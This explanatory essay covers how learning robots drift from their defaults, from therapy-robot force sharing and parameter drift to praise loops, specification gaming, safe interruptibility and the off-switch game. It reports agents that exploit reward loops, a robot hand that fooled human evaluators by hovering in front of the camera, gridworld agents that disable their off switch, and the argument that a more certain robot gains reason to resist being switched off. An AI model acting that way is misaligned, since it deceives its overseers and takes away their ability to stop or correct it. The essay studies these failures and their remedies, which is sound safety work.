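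### A ten-newton lift

Suppose that lifting an arm takes 10 newtons and that every missing newton leaves the hand 1 centimetre too low. After each lift, the robot chooses its next force with the rule

$$\text{next force} = f \times \text{last force} + 0.4 \times \text{error in cm}.$$

The number $f$ is the share of its previous force that the robot keeps. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe several therapy robots with rules of this form. One, MIT-MANUS, adjusted its timing and stiffness with $f = 1$, which means no forgetting.

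If the patient does nothing, the two versions begin alike and then separate.

| Lift | Force with $f = 1$ | Error | Force with $f = 0.9$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 N | 10 cm | 0 N | 10 cm |
| 2 | 4.0 N | 6.0 cm | 4.0 N | 6.0 cm |
| 3 | 6.4 N | 3.6 cm | 6.0 N | 4.0 cm |
| 4 | 7.8 N | 2.2 cm | 7.0 N | 3.0 cm |
| 5 | 8.7 N | 1.3 cm | 7.5 N | 2.5 cm |
| Eventually | 10 N | 0 cm | 8 N | 2 cm |

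With $f = 0.9$, the robot's force levels off at 8 newtons because the robot then forgets 0.8 newtons per lift and regains $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ from the error. This leaves an error of 2 centimetres, so a patient who wants to reach the target has to supply some force. If they steadily supply 5 newtons, the robot settles at 4 and the error shrinks to 1 centimetre. Whatever the patient contributes, the robot ends up providing 80% of the remaining force needed.

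With $f = 1$, the patient has no error to respond to. The robot can reduce its force only if the hand rises above the target, so a patient would have to overshoot to take back the work, but can ease off without penalty.

Wolbrecht and colleagues suggest that the human motor system has its own forgetting factor and reduces its effort when errors are small. If the patient adapts by the same rule as the robot, with $f = 0.9$ and a gain of 0.4, both start at zero, and the robot's own $f$ is 1, the two share the work at first. After five updates, the robot supplies 5.6 newtons and the patient 3.9. After 20 updates the split is 7.8 to 1.9, and after 50 it is 9.5 to 0.4. The patient's effort keeps fading but the robot's force does not, so the robot eventually supplies all the force.

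If the robot also has $f = 0.9$, the patient and the robot each settle at 4.4 newtons, with an error of 1.1 centimetres. A weaker patient, who responds to error only a quarter as strongly, settles at 1.7 newtons and the robot at 6.7. The human half of this model is invented, but the model reproduces the pattern in the experiment, where the robot gives everyone full support unless it forgets, in which case support depends on the person's ability.

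### Making the missing effort visible

Tracking error is a poor way to detect this kind of override because it gets smaller as the default disappears. Wolbrecht and colleagues found the problem by comparing the robot's lifting force with the weight of the arm. A household robot would need a similar measure of its share of the work.

Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, argue that forgetting alone still hides slacking. When a patient does less, the error grows briefly, then shrinks again as the robot increases its help. Their controller therefore uses two separate numbers between 0 and 1. $A$ scales the robot's force towards the intended path, and $B$ scales how strongly the robot responds to the patient's force.

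The controller uses model predictive control. Every 10 milliseconds, it predicts the next 20 steps and plans the values of $A$ and $B$ that best balance several aims, including staying on the path, responding to useful effort and avoiding unnecessary help. It applies only the first step of that plan before calculating again.

The researchers first tested it with one healthy participant, who followed a circle on a flat surface while contributing too little, then an appropriate amount, then too much. Between the first and second stages, the average value of $A$ fell from 0.68 to 0.43 and that of $B$ rose from 0.35 to almost 1. The position error fell from 57 to 19 millimetres. In the third stage, the robot slightly resisted the participant.

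They then compared their controller with an ordinary error-based one and with Wolbrecht and colleagues' forgetting method. All three received the same artificial record of a person's force, in which the person's contribution dropped to 45% for ten of the 30 seconds. The error-based controller increased its help almost at once, and the forgetting controller did so after a delay. Their controller raised $A$ and lowered $B$, so the drop in effort was visible in those two values.

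Kim and colleagues summarise the result with a participation ratio, the person's share of the combined force after scaling by $B$. It was 0.595 for the error-based controller, 0.535 for the forgetting controller and 0.282 for theirs. They count the lowest value as the best because it shows the slacking most clearly. But their controller had reduced $B$, which lowers the ratio even if the person's effort stays the same, so the ratio does not measure effort directly. The forgetting controller tracked the path best, with a typical error of 22 millimetres, compared with 32 for the new controller and about the same for the error-based one.

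The new controller also responded to slacking by helping more. The comparison used an artificial record, in which effort can't change in response to the robot, so it doesn't show whether the method would make a real patient try harder. The method's most practical use is as a warning signal, since an engineer could log $A$ and $B$ and look for sessions in which the robot's share keeps rising.

### When parameters drift

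The growing lift force is an example of parameter drift, in which an adaptive controller's parameters slowly move away from useful values. The patient's behaviour caused the drift in this case, but sensor noise alone can also cause it.

A robot might stiffen its arm after every movement by adding $0.1 \times \text{error}^2$ to a stiffness setting. Suppose the arm is exactly where it should be, but a noisy sensor alternates between reading 0.5 centimetres too high and 0.5 too low. The errors average zero, but each squared error is 0.25, so every movement adds 0.025 to the setting. After 1,000 movements it has risen by 25, even though nothing needed correcting.

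According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers had realised by the early 1980s that even adaptive laws designed for stability could fail under disturbances or physical effects missing from the model. One solution was to keep the system's commands varied enough to identify the right parameters from the data. A household robot that carries the same mug along the same route every morning gets little of that variety. The other was to modify the learning law, a change Annaswamy and Fradkov compare to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises extreme parameter values during training.

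Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, measured drift in the autopilot of a quadcopter, a four-rotor drone. In their group's earlier work, some of the autopilot's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to errors, had drifted until the autopilot failed. Some kept changing even after the drone was following its route acceptably.

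In the new tests, the researchers compared a fixed autopilot with four adaptive ones on a winding route, first in simulation and then with a real drone. Three of the adaptive autopilots ignored small errors when they adjusted the gains for the drone's rotation. All four followed the route about equally well, and better than the fixed one. But in the one that learned from every error, the gains drifted and the drone's pitch, its forward and backward tilt, began to oscillate rapidly. Ignoring small errors reduced the drift and suppressed the oscillations. This difference would not have been noticeable from the drone's position alone, just as the slacking would not have been noticeable from the movement of the patient's hand.

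### Leakage, projection and dead zones

Engineers have three standard ways to limit drift. As Chee and colleagues note, such changes trade some tracking performance for robustness.

**Leakage** stops a drifting parameter from growing without limit. If the robot with the noisy sensor keeps only 99% of its extra stiffness after each movement, the extra stiffness settles at 2.5. But leakage also erodes useful learning, so some error has to remain to keep renewing it. In Wolbrecht and colleagues' stability analysis, the upper limit on that error grows with the force the arm needs, so a heavier arm can sag further.

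The value that a parameter leaks towards also matters. Pneu-WREX's learned force leaks towards zero, as it must if the robot is to help as little as possible. In the rule that learns objective weights from pushes, the weights would need to leak towards the designers' starting values, and the robot would then gradually lose the lessons the family intended along with the accidental ones.

Steady pressure can also override a default despite leakage. Suppose the speed limit on the landing starts at 0.2 metres per second, each morning's shove adds 0.05, and the robot forgets 10% of the excess every day. The excess stops growing at $0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5$, so the limit settles at 0.7. It stays there as long as the family keeps shoving, and would return to 0.2 if they stopped.

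**Projection** puts hard bounds on a parameter. If the designers allow the speed limit to vary only between 0.1 and 0.3, no number of shoves can raise it above 0.3. The designers have to know the right range in advance, because bounds that are too tight prevent useful learning and wide ones allow a lot of drift. Bounding a parameter also doesn't necessarily bound the robot's actions. In the earlier cost formula for the landing, a minimum value for the safety weight $w_s$ wouldn't stop the robot from doubling its speed if the time weight $w_t$ rose eightfold.

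**Dead zones** stop the robot from learning when errors are small. A dead zone of 0.6 centimetres would eliminate the noisy sensor's effect, but the robot would never correct real errors below that threshold. Chee and colleagues tried three shapes of dead zone on a drone. The simplest, which switches abruptly from ignoring an error to using all of it, gave the least drift and the steadiest flight. None of the three made the drone follow its route significantly worse.

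The ten-newton lift shows why leakage suits the therapy robot best. Suppose the patient relaxes until the robot's force settles, then starts responding to error with the same rule as before.

| Robot's learning rule | Robot's force while the patient relaxes | Robot's force afterwards | Patient's force afterwards | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 N | 10 N | 0 N | 0 cm |
| Leakage, $f = 0.9$ | 8 N | 4.4 N | 4.4 N | 1.1 cm |
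| Projection, maximum 6 N | 6 N | 6 N | 3.2 N | 0.8 cm |
| Dead zone of 2 cm | 8.7 N | 8.7 N | 1.0 N | 0.3 cm |

A maximum of 6 newtons guarantees that the patient has something to do, but the robot keeps giving all 6 to someone who could manage with less, and 6 is too little for a patient who needs 8. The dead zone stops the robot from learning the last bit of lifting, but it also prevents the robot from unlearning the rest, because it ignores the small errors that remain. Only leakage reduces the robot's help as the patient starts to work. Projection makes more sense for a default such as a maximum speed near stairs, because the designers care more about never crossing the limit than about adjusting gradually.

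Adaptive control's best-known accident had a more complicated cause than drift. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its adaptive controller was designed to keep its gains as high as possible and lower them when it detected signs of instability. Engineers long blamed the adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced much of the accident in a simulation in which one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness, and concluded that the adaptive gains could not compensate for the loss. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an electrical disturbance from experimental equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions. Their causal factors include that lack of testing and the failure of the aircraft's design and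 ground control to alert the pilot. They list the design of the adaptive gains only as a contributing factor, but they also found that the control system drove the control surfaces into the rapid oscillations that destroyed the aircraft.

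## Robots trained by praise and blame

The therapy robot could measure its own error against the correct position of the patient's hand. A robot that learns from praise and blame has no such target, so it depends on the rewards people give it. This suits a household, since anyone can praise a robot without knowing how to program it. But for most chores the robot's default is to finish and then stop, and generous praise can override that default by making an unfinished chore more rewarding than a finished one.

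### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how untrained people give rewards. Eighteen people played *Sophie's Kitchen*, a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. With five objects and four locations, the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states.

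Players could communicate with the robot only by using the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. The algorithm treated a reward about an object like any other reward.

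All but one of the players succeeded, but they did not use reward as the algorithm assumed. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the pattern. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on blame because it produced no visible reaction. Players also gave more feedback as the session went on.

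Many players also used reward to guide the robot's next action. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had done nothing with the object to deserve praise, so they probably meant that it should pick the object up. Q-learning cannot represent such a hint. It credits the reward to past actions, so praise for the bowl could strengthen a useless action the robot had just taken.

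In a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot so that it could use guidance. When a second group of players taught it, it learned significantly better on several measures. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends that the robot also look at whatever it is about to use. People adjust their rewards as they work out how a robot learns, so they teach better when they can see what it will do next.

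### How TAMER learns from approval

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed a method, TAMER, specifically for learning from human reward. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the method as having three parts.

1. **Credit.** People take a moment to react, so TAMER assigns each reward to what the robot did slightly earlier. In one set of experiments, it looked between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds back.
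2. **Prediction.** It trains a model to predict how much reward the person would give for each action in each state.
3. **Action.** The robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The third part considers only the next action. Most reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, but gives them less weight the further away they are. If $r_0$ is the reward for the next action, $r_1$ the reward for the one after it, and so on, the robot tries to maximise

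$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the robot ignores everything after the next action, as TAMER does. At 1, a reward an hour from now counts as much as an immediate one.

When engineers program the reward themselves, they rarely set $\gamma$ below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers who used human reward had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or 0.75, a pattern nobody had pointed out or explained.

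### A robot that won't come in

A short calculation shows why the lower values work. Suppose a robot has swept the garden path and is standing beside the back door. If it goes in, its owner gives it a reward of 2 and the task ends. If it takes a step along the path instead, it earns 1 because the owner likes it to keep off the flowerbeds. Stepping back to the door earns −0.5. The robot can repeat these two steps indefinitely.

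With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth

$$1 - 0.5(0.9) + 0.9^2 - 0.5(0.9^3) + \dots = \frac{1 - 0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.9.$$

Going in is worth only 2, so the robot takes the loop. Two steps later it is back at the door with the same choice, so it takes the loop again and never goes in.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of going in | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
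| 0 | 1 | 2 | Goes in |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Goes in |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2 | Goes in |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2 | Stays on the path |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 2 | Stays on the path |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2 | Stays on the path |

The robot's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.84. At 0.99, the owner would have to reward going in more than 25 times as much as a step along the path. At 1, no reward for going in would be large enough.

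The robot no longer follows its default of finishing the job, even though the owner praised only behaviour they liked and gave the largest reward for the right ending. A programmed reward can cause the same problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the program for hitting green blocks along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

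### Testing for praise loops

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They first looked for it in recorded training sessions from an earlier study, in which 19 people had used TAMER to teach a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. They trained new learners on each of the 19 models of predicted praise, using a range of discount factors.

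Performance was best at low discount factors. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible score, and at 1 all 19 did. Each model was built from the same praise in every run, so the trainers' feedback could not explain the difference.

Of these trainers and the 27 others who taught TAMER to play Tetris, 46 people in all, 45 gave more praise than blame and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to programs that could not clear ten lines in a game.

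The 19 car trainers had taught a learner that ignored future rewards, and they might have rewarded another kind of learner differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live online experiment in which they asked people to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors, and the researchers analysed 42 sessions.

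The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer reached the water five times when the factor was 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006) than when the robots ignored future rewards. In 35 of the 42 sessions, the person had created at least one loop in which the rewards added up to a positive total. Half of the people who gave more blame than praise had still created such a loop. One person whose robot used a factor of 0.9 reported that it responded only to the punishment key.

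### What a short-sighted robot can't learn

A robot with a discount factor of 0 ignores future praise, so it gains nothing from praise loops. But its owner then has to teach it every step. The robot learns which moves the owner likes in each place, but not where those moves are meant to lead. If a wheelbarrow blocks the garden path, a robot trained this way has no reason to look for another route to the door.

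Knox and Stone found a way to keep a high discount factor in the maze. When the robot reached the water, they sent it back to the start and counted the rewards from its next trip as a consequence of finishing the last one. Finishing therefore no longer put an end to the praise it could receive.

In the garden example, suppose going in leads to another sweeping job, and the robot takes four praised steps before it reaches the door again. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in is worth about 12.4, compared with 2.9 for the loop. But the remedy depends on those later rewards. If the next trip took 20 steps and the robot earned no reward until it went in again, going in would be worth only 2.3, and the robot would stay on the path.

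In the maze, this version of the task largely removed the disadvantage of valuing the future. Robots with a factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, although the differences from 0, 0.7 and 0.9 were not significant. The researchers then tested whether the successful robots had learned more than the route. From ten squares off the best route, 18 of the 19 robots with a factor of 0.99 reached the water every time. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of those 19 found a way around it, compared with one of the 14 robots with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor.

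The maze was small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. A robot in a real house could not do that for every possible state, so Knox and Stone also tested a learner that mostly updated squares near its current position. This learner took a median of 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the original learner. They attribute this to praise making familiar squares look better than distant ones, which still had their starting value of zero. Generous praise could keep a household robot in the rooms where it has already been praised.

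### Praise as a message

People may create these loops because they don't think of praise as a reward to be earned. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), using a game about training dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Thirty-nine people watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats.

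The researchers then added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that followed the path towards the house and returned through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20, so a dog that wanted as many treats as possible would have kept walking in circles. About nine in ten participants thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, which suggests they did not assume that dogs ignore later rewards.

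Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward mainly to tell a learner whether an action was correct. A learner can interpret reward that way too. Suppose it initially thinks a step is equally likely to be right or wrong, and assumes that owners praise right steps nine times out of ten and wrong ones once out of ten. After the step is praised once, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1, and after it is praised twice, they are 81 to 1. More praise for the step would make the learner more certain, but it has no other reason to seek that praise.

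This also helps explain TAMER's success. When the discount factor is 0, a learner that maximises reward makes the same choices as one that treats reward as a judgement of its last action.

Neither approach works in every case, because people comment on different things. Seventeen of the 39 people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 responded to where the dog was, praising any step that kept it on the path, even if it led away from the house. If steps in both directions earn the same praise, a robot with a discount factor of 0 has no basis for choosing the step toward the door.

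In a larger set of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues had people train virtual dogs that actually learned from their feedback. In one experiment, 180 people each trained one dog over ten game days. The dogs used six learning algorithms, of which four maximised reward and two treated it as information about the correct action.

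People taught the dog to stay on the path with all six algorithms, but they could reliably teach it to enter the house only if it treated reward as information. Dogs with the other algorithms tended to keep collecting praise on the path. All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wrong turns, so the task was not too hard for them. The results were similar when the dogs made no random moves, and when the learner was a virtual child.

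People did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when the dog exploited that praise. They gave slightly more to the dogs whose algorithms planned ahead, which exploited it best. This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, where most people gave more blame than praise if the robot had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1. Both results can be true, since a person can scold a robot for turning back and still praise every step forward.

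Praise fades once a learner has mastered its task. When Ho and colleagues showed participants a dog that walked to the house perfectly for seven game days, participants gradually praised each step less, and their total feedback for the six-step loop was, on average, no longer clearly above zero. A robot that keeps circling never masters its task, so its owner may go on encouraging it.

### Looking successful to the person watching

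People who train a robot by praise and blame reward what it appears to do, which may differ from what it does. Krakovna and colleagues recount a well-known case from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people judged a simulated robot hand's behaviour to train it to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The learning algorithm needed no notion of deception, because the hand simply repeated behaviour that earned approval.

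A discount factor of 0 would not have prevented this, because even the immediate reward was wrong. The same thing could happen in a home. Suppose a robot's default is to put toys in their box, but its owner usually glances in from the doorway and praises it if the floor looks clear. Pushing the toys behind the sofa earns the same praise and takes less time, so a robot that learns from this praise could stop using the box.

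### Finding and breaking a loop

The amount of praise a robot receives is a poor guide to whether it still follows its defaults. In Knox and Stone's tests with the simulated car, the total predicted praise per attempt rose as performance fell. Engineers would therefore need to record separately how many chores the robot starts and finishes. If its praise rises while it finishes fewer chores, it may have found a loop of actions that earns praise without completing the chore.

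Engineers can also search the robot's model of predicted praise for loops with a positive total. Knox and Stone could search for exact loops because their maze had only 30 squares. A real robot almost never returns to the same state, so engineers would have to look for sequences of movements that bring it back close to its starting state.

The family will probably notice too. In one of the dog-training experiments, people's ratings of the dog's ability tracked how often it chose the correct move, with an average correlation of 0.93. But people kept praising dogs that exploited them, so engineers shouldn't expect a family to correct the problem by changing how it gives praise.

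If the robot stores its predictions of praise separately from its discount factor, as in Knox and Stone's experiments, an engineer can lower the discount factor without deleting anything the family taught it. In those experiments, the same models that produced the worst possible driving at a discount factor of 1 produced good driving at low discount factors.

An engineer who wants the robot to keep planning ahead can change the rewards instead. If stepping back to the garden door carried a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for stepping away from it, the loop would never be worth more than 1 and the robot would go in at any discount factor. More generally, the software can give each place a score and reward the robot only for changes in that score, so that retracing a step cancels the reward for taking it.

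None of these changes would fix the hovering hand, because the evaluator would still mistakenly approve of it. Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct a robot that exploits such mistakes. To give that feedback, someone would have to see the hand from another angle, and an owner would have to look behind the sofa for the toys.

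## When pressing stop teaches the robot to avoid being stopped

Stopping on command is the most important default to preserve during learning, because people rely on it when any other default fails. But a robot that stops halfway through a chore usually misses the reward for finishing. If it learns from reward, it can learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable the stop button if it is able to.

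### A robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though carrying is still the more important job.

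Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as a forced action. The stop button leaves the task as it was and temporarily replaces the robot's choice with another one, such as standing still or backing away from an edge. If the robot's own policy $\pi$ would choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it actually takes that action is

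$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the forced behaviour. $I(s)$ indicates whether the situation calls for a stop. For example, it could be 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. If the situation calls for a stop, the robot obeys with probability $\theta$.

A robot is safely interruptible if being stopped doesn't distort what it learns about its task. However often people have stopped it, its own choices must tend towards those that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. It should neither avoid stops nor seek them. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats this as one part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building AI systems that let their makers correct them.

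### Tidying the hall

Suppose a household robot can tidy the hall for a reward of 10 or the kitchen for a reward of 7. People often pass through the hall, and half the time someone stops the robot there and it earns nothing. Nobody stops it in the kitchen. If the robot learns by averaging the rewards it received, it values the hall at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ and starts going to the kitchen instead. It would switch whenever people stopped it in the hall more than 30% of the time.

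This robot still obeys every press of the button. The default it has lost is tidying the hall first.

Whether a robot learns this lesson depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Q-learning, the method that Sophie used in the baking game, and a close relative called Sarsa both store a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action in each situation. After every step they move that value a little towards a target:

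$$\text{Q-learning target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

The reward for the step is $r$, the next situation is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which can be 1 in this example. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if that action is forced.

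Suppose the robot has already learned that, in the hall, tidying is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. It now has to learn the value of going into the hall. If it averages its targets over four visits and someone stops it on two of them, the values change as follows.

| Visit | What happens in the hall | Sarsa's value for going in | Q-learning's value for going in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot tidies | 10 | 10 |
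| 2 | Someone stops it | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | The robot tidies | 6.7 | 10 |
| 4 | Someone stops it | 5 | 10 |

After the second visit, Sarsa gives the hall a lower value than the kitchen, so the robot returns to the hall only when it picks an action at random. Q-learning keeps the hall's value at 10 because tidying was still the best action there, even when the robot couldn't take it.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term. When someone stops the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The robot would nearly always have tidied, so the target is 10 again, except when the policy occasionally makes a random choice.

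Q-learning avoids the bias only if the robot's records are right. Suppose the software records that the robot chose to tidy and earned 0, when it stood still because someone had stopped it. The value of tidying the hall then falls to 5, and Q-learning too sends the robot to the kitchen.

Safe interruptibility also lowers the robot's reward while the stops continue. The robot that keeps trying the hall earns 5 per attempt, and the one that avoids it earns 7. An engineer who compared the two by reward alone would wrongly choose the one that avoids the hall.

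### What the proof assumes

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible under several assumptions, most of which fail in a home.

| Assumption | In a home |
|---|---|
| The designers have given the robot the correct reward | Often fails, since people may press stop because the robot is doing the wrong thing |
| There is a finite list of situations, and the next one depends only on the current situation and action | Fails, because people and clutter vary endlessly and the robot sees only part of them |
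| The robot can get from any situation to any other | Fails once it has broken a vase |
| It tries every action in every situation again and again, while its random choices gradually fade | Fails, because nobody would let it try everything near the stairs |
| Its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate | Fails if the robot keeps adapting at a constant rate |
| Rewards have upper and lower limits | Holds |

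The robot has to try everything, but if it treats "in the hall with the button pressed" as a situation of its own and always stops there, it never finds out what its other actions would do. The proof therefore requires $\theta$ to start slightly below 1 and rise over time without reaching it. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the robot would ignore the button in a tenth of steps after 100 visits to such a situation and in a hundredth after 10,000. Designers can choose a smaller share, but the proof requires it to be above zero, and a family would hardly accept a stop button that sometimes does nothing.

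Without these assumptions, the robot is no longer guaranteed to learn the best policy. There is still reason to record forced actions correctly, because counting a stop against the hall biases a robot in a messy house just as it biases one that learns with a small table of values.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes that when someone presses the button, the learner moves into a simulation, where it keeps collecting simulated reward until the interruption ends. In a small test world, a learner without this protection took a detour to disable the button and earned 9,945 points. With the simulation, it earned 9,967, the maximum possible, so disabling the button offered no advantage. A household version would need a convincing simulation of the house.

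Orseau and Armstrong leave planned stops as an open problem. If a family always switches its robot off at 10 p.m., a robot that acts as if nobody will ever stop it again might start mopping at 9:55. The family would want it to take the stop into account.

### Tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of whether learning programs tamper with their off switch. A simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. It has to pass a square that, half the time, holds it until the episode ends. It can first make a detour to a button that disables this interruption.

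The researchers trained two programs for a million steps each: A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the behaviour it carries out, and Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. But the researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action it executed during an interruption rather than the one it had proposed.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found a drawback to ignoring interruptions. They compared four learners on a version of the off-switch test and on a second grid that contains whisky. Drinking it gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

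| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which test variants of a whole policy and favour those that earn most | Yes | No |

Learners that ignore stops also ignore damage to themselves, since both replace the chosen action with a different one. A household robot might, for example, fail to learn to avoid a wet floor that makes its wheels slip. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can separate the two cases by choosing which action the robot logs. If it logs the executed action after a stop and the chosen action after a slip, Q-learning will disregard the stop but learn to avoid the wet floor.

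In another of their tests, a supervisor ran each policy in simulation and blocked it in reality if the simulated copy exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept blocking it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable, although it received less reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

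A good score on such a test can also be accidental. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the grids to four language models from 2025 without explaining the goal or the rules. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 for safe behaviour, close to the estimated maximum, while GPT-5-mini scored −17.8 and GPT-4.1-mini −45.9. The researchers read Qwen's runs and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. An engineer who saw only the score would have concluded that the model accepted interruptions.

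### A robot that is unsure what people want

Safe interruptibility prevents a robot from learning anything about its task when it is stopped. This works well when someone stops the robot only to get past it. But if someone stops it because it was about to throw away their post, the stop contains information the robot needs.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that uses this information. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take a particular action at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

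A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive. What the robot gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the robot considers possible. This is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

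For example, the robot might be about to throw away a pile of papers. Doing so is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −10 if they are not. The last column shows what happens if the person decides wrongly 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Gain from waiting | Gain if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
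| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

As the robot becomes more certain, it has less reason to leave the switch alone. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot in this example has reason to avoid being switched off as soon as it considers itself less likely to be wrong than the person. This is a problem for any robot that learns from its household, because every lesson about what the family wants can make it more certain, and so it can learn to resist the switch without anyone teaching it to.

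### Objections to the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They also rule out making the robot extremely unsure as a remedy, because a robot that doubts everything can't choose useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

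The original analysis of the off-switch game assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Even in this more general analysis, the robot defers only when it estimates that deferring is the better choice.

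Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether uncertainty leads a robot to defer to people. A robot might not value learning, and then the chance to learn from the person's decision would give it no reason to wait. Even if it does value learning, it might not be certain that it would learn what people want.

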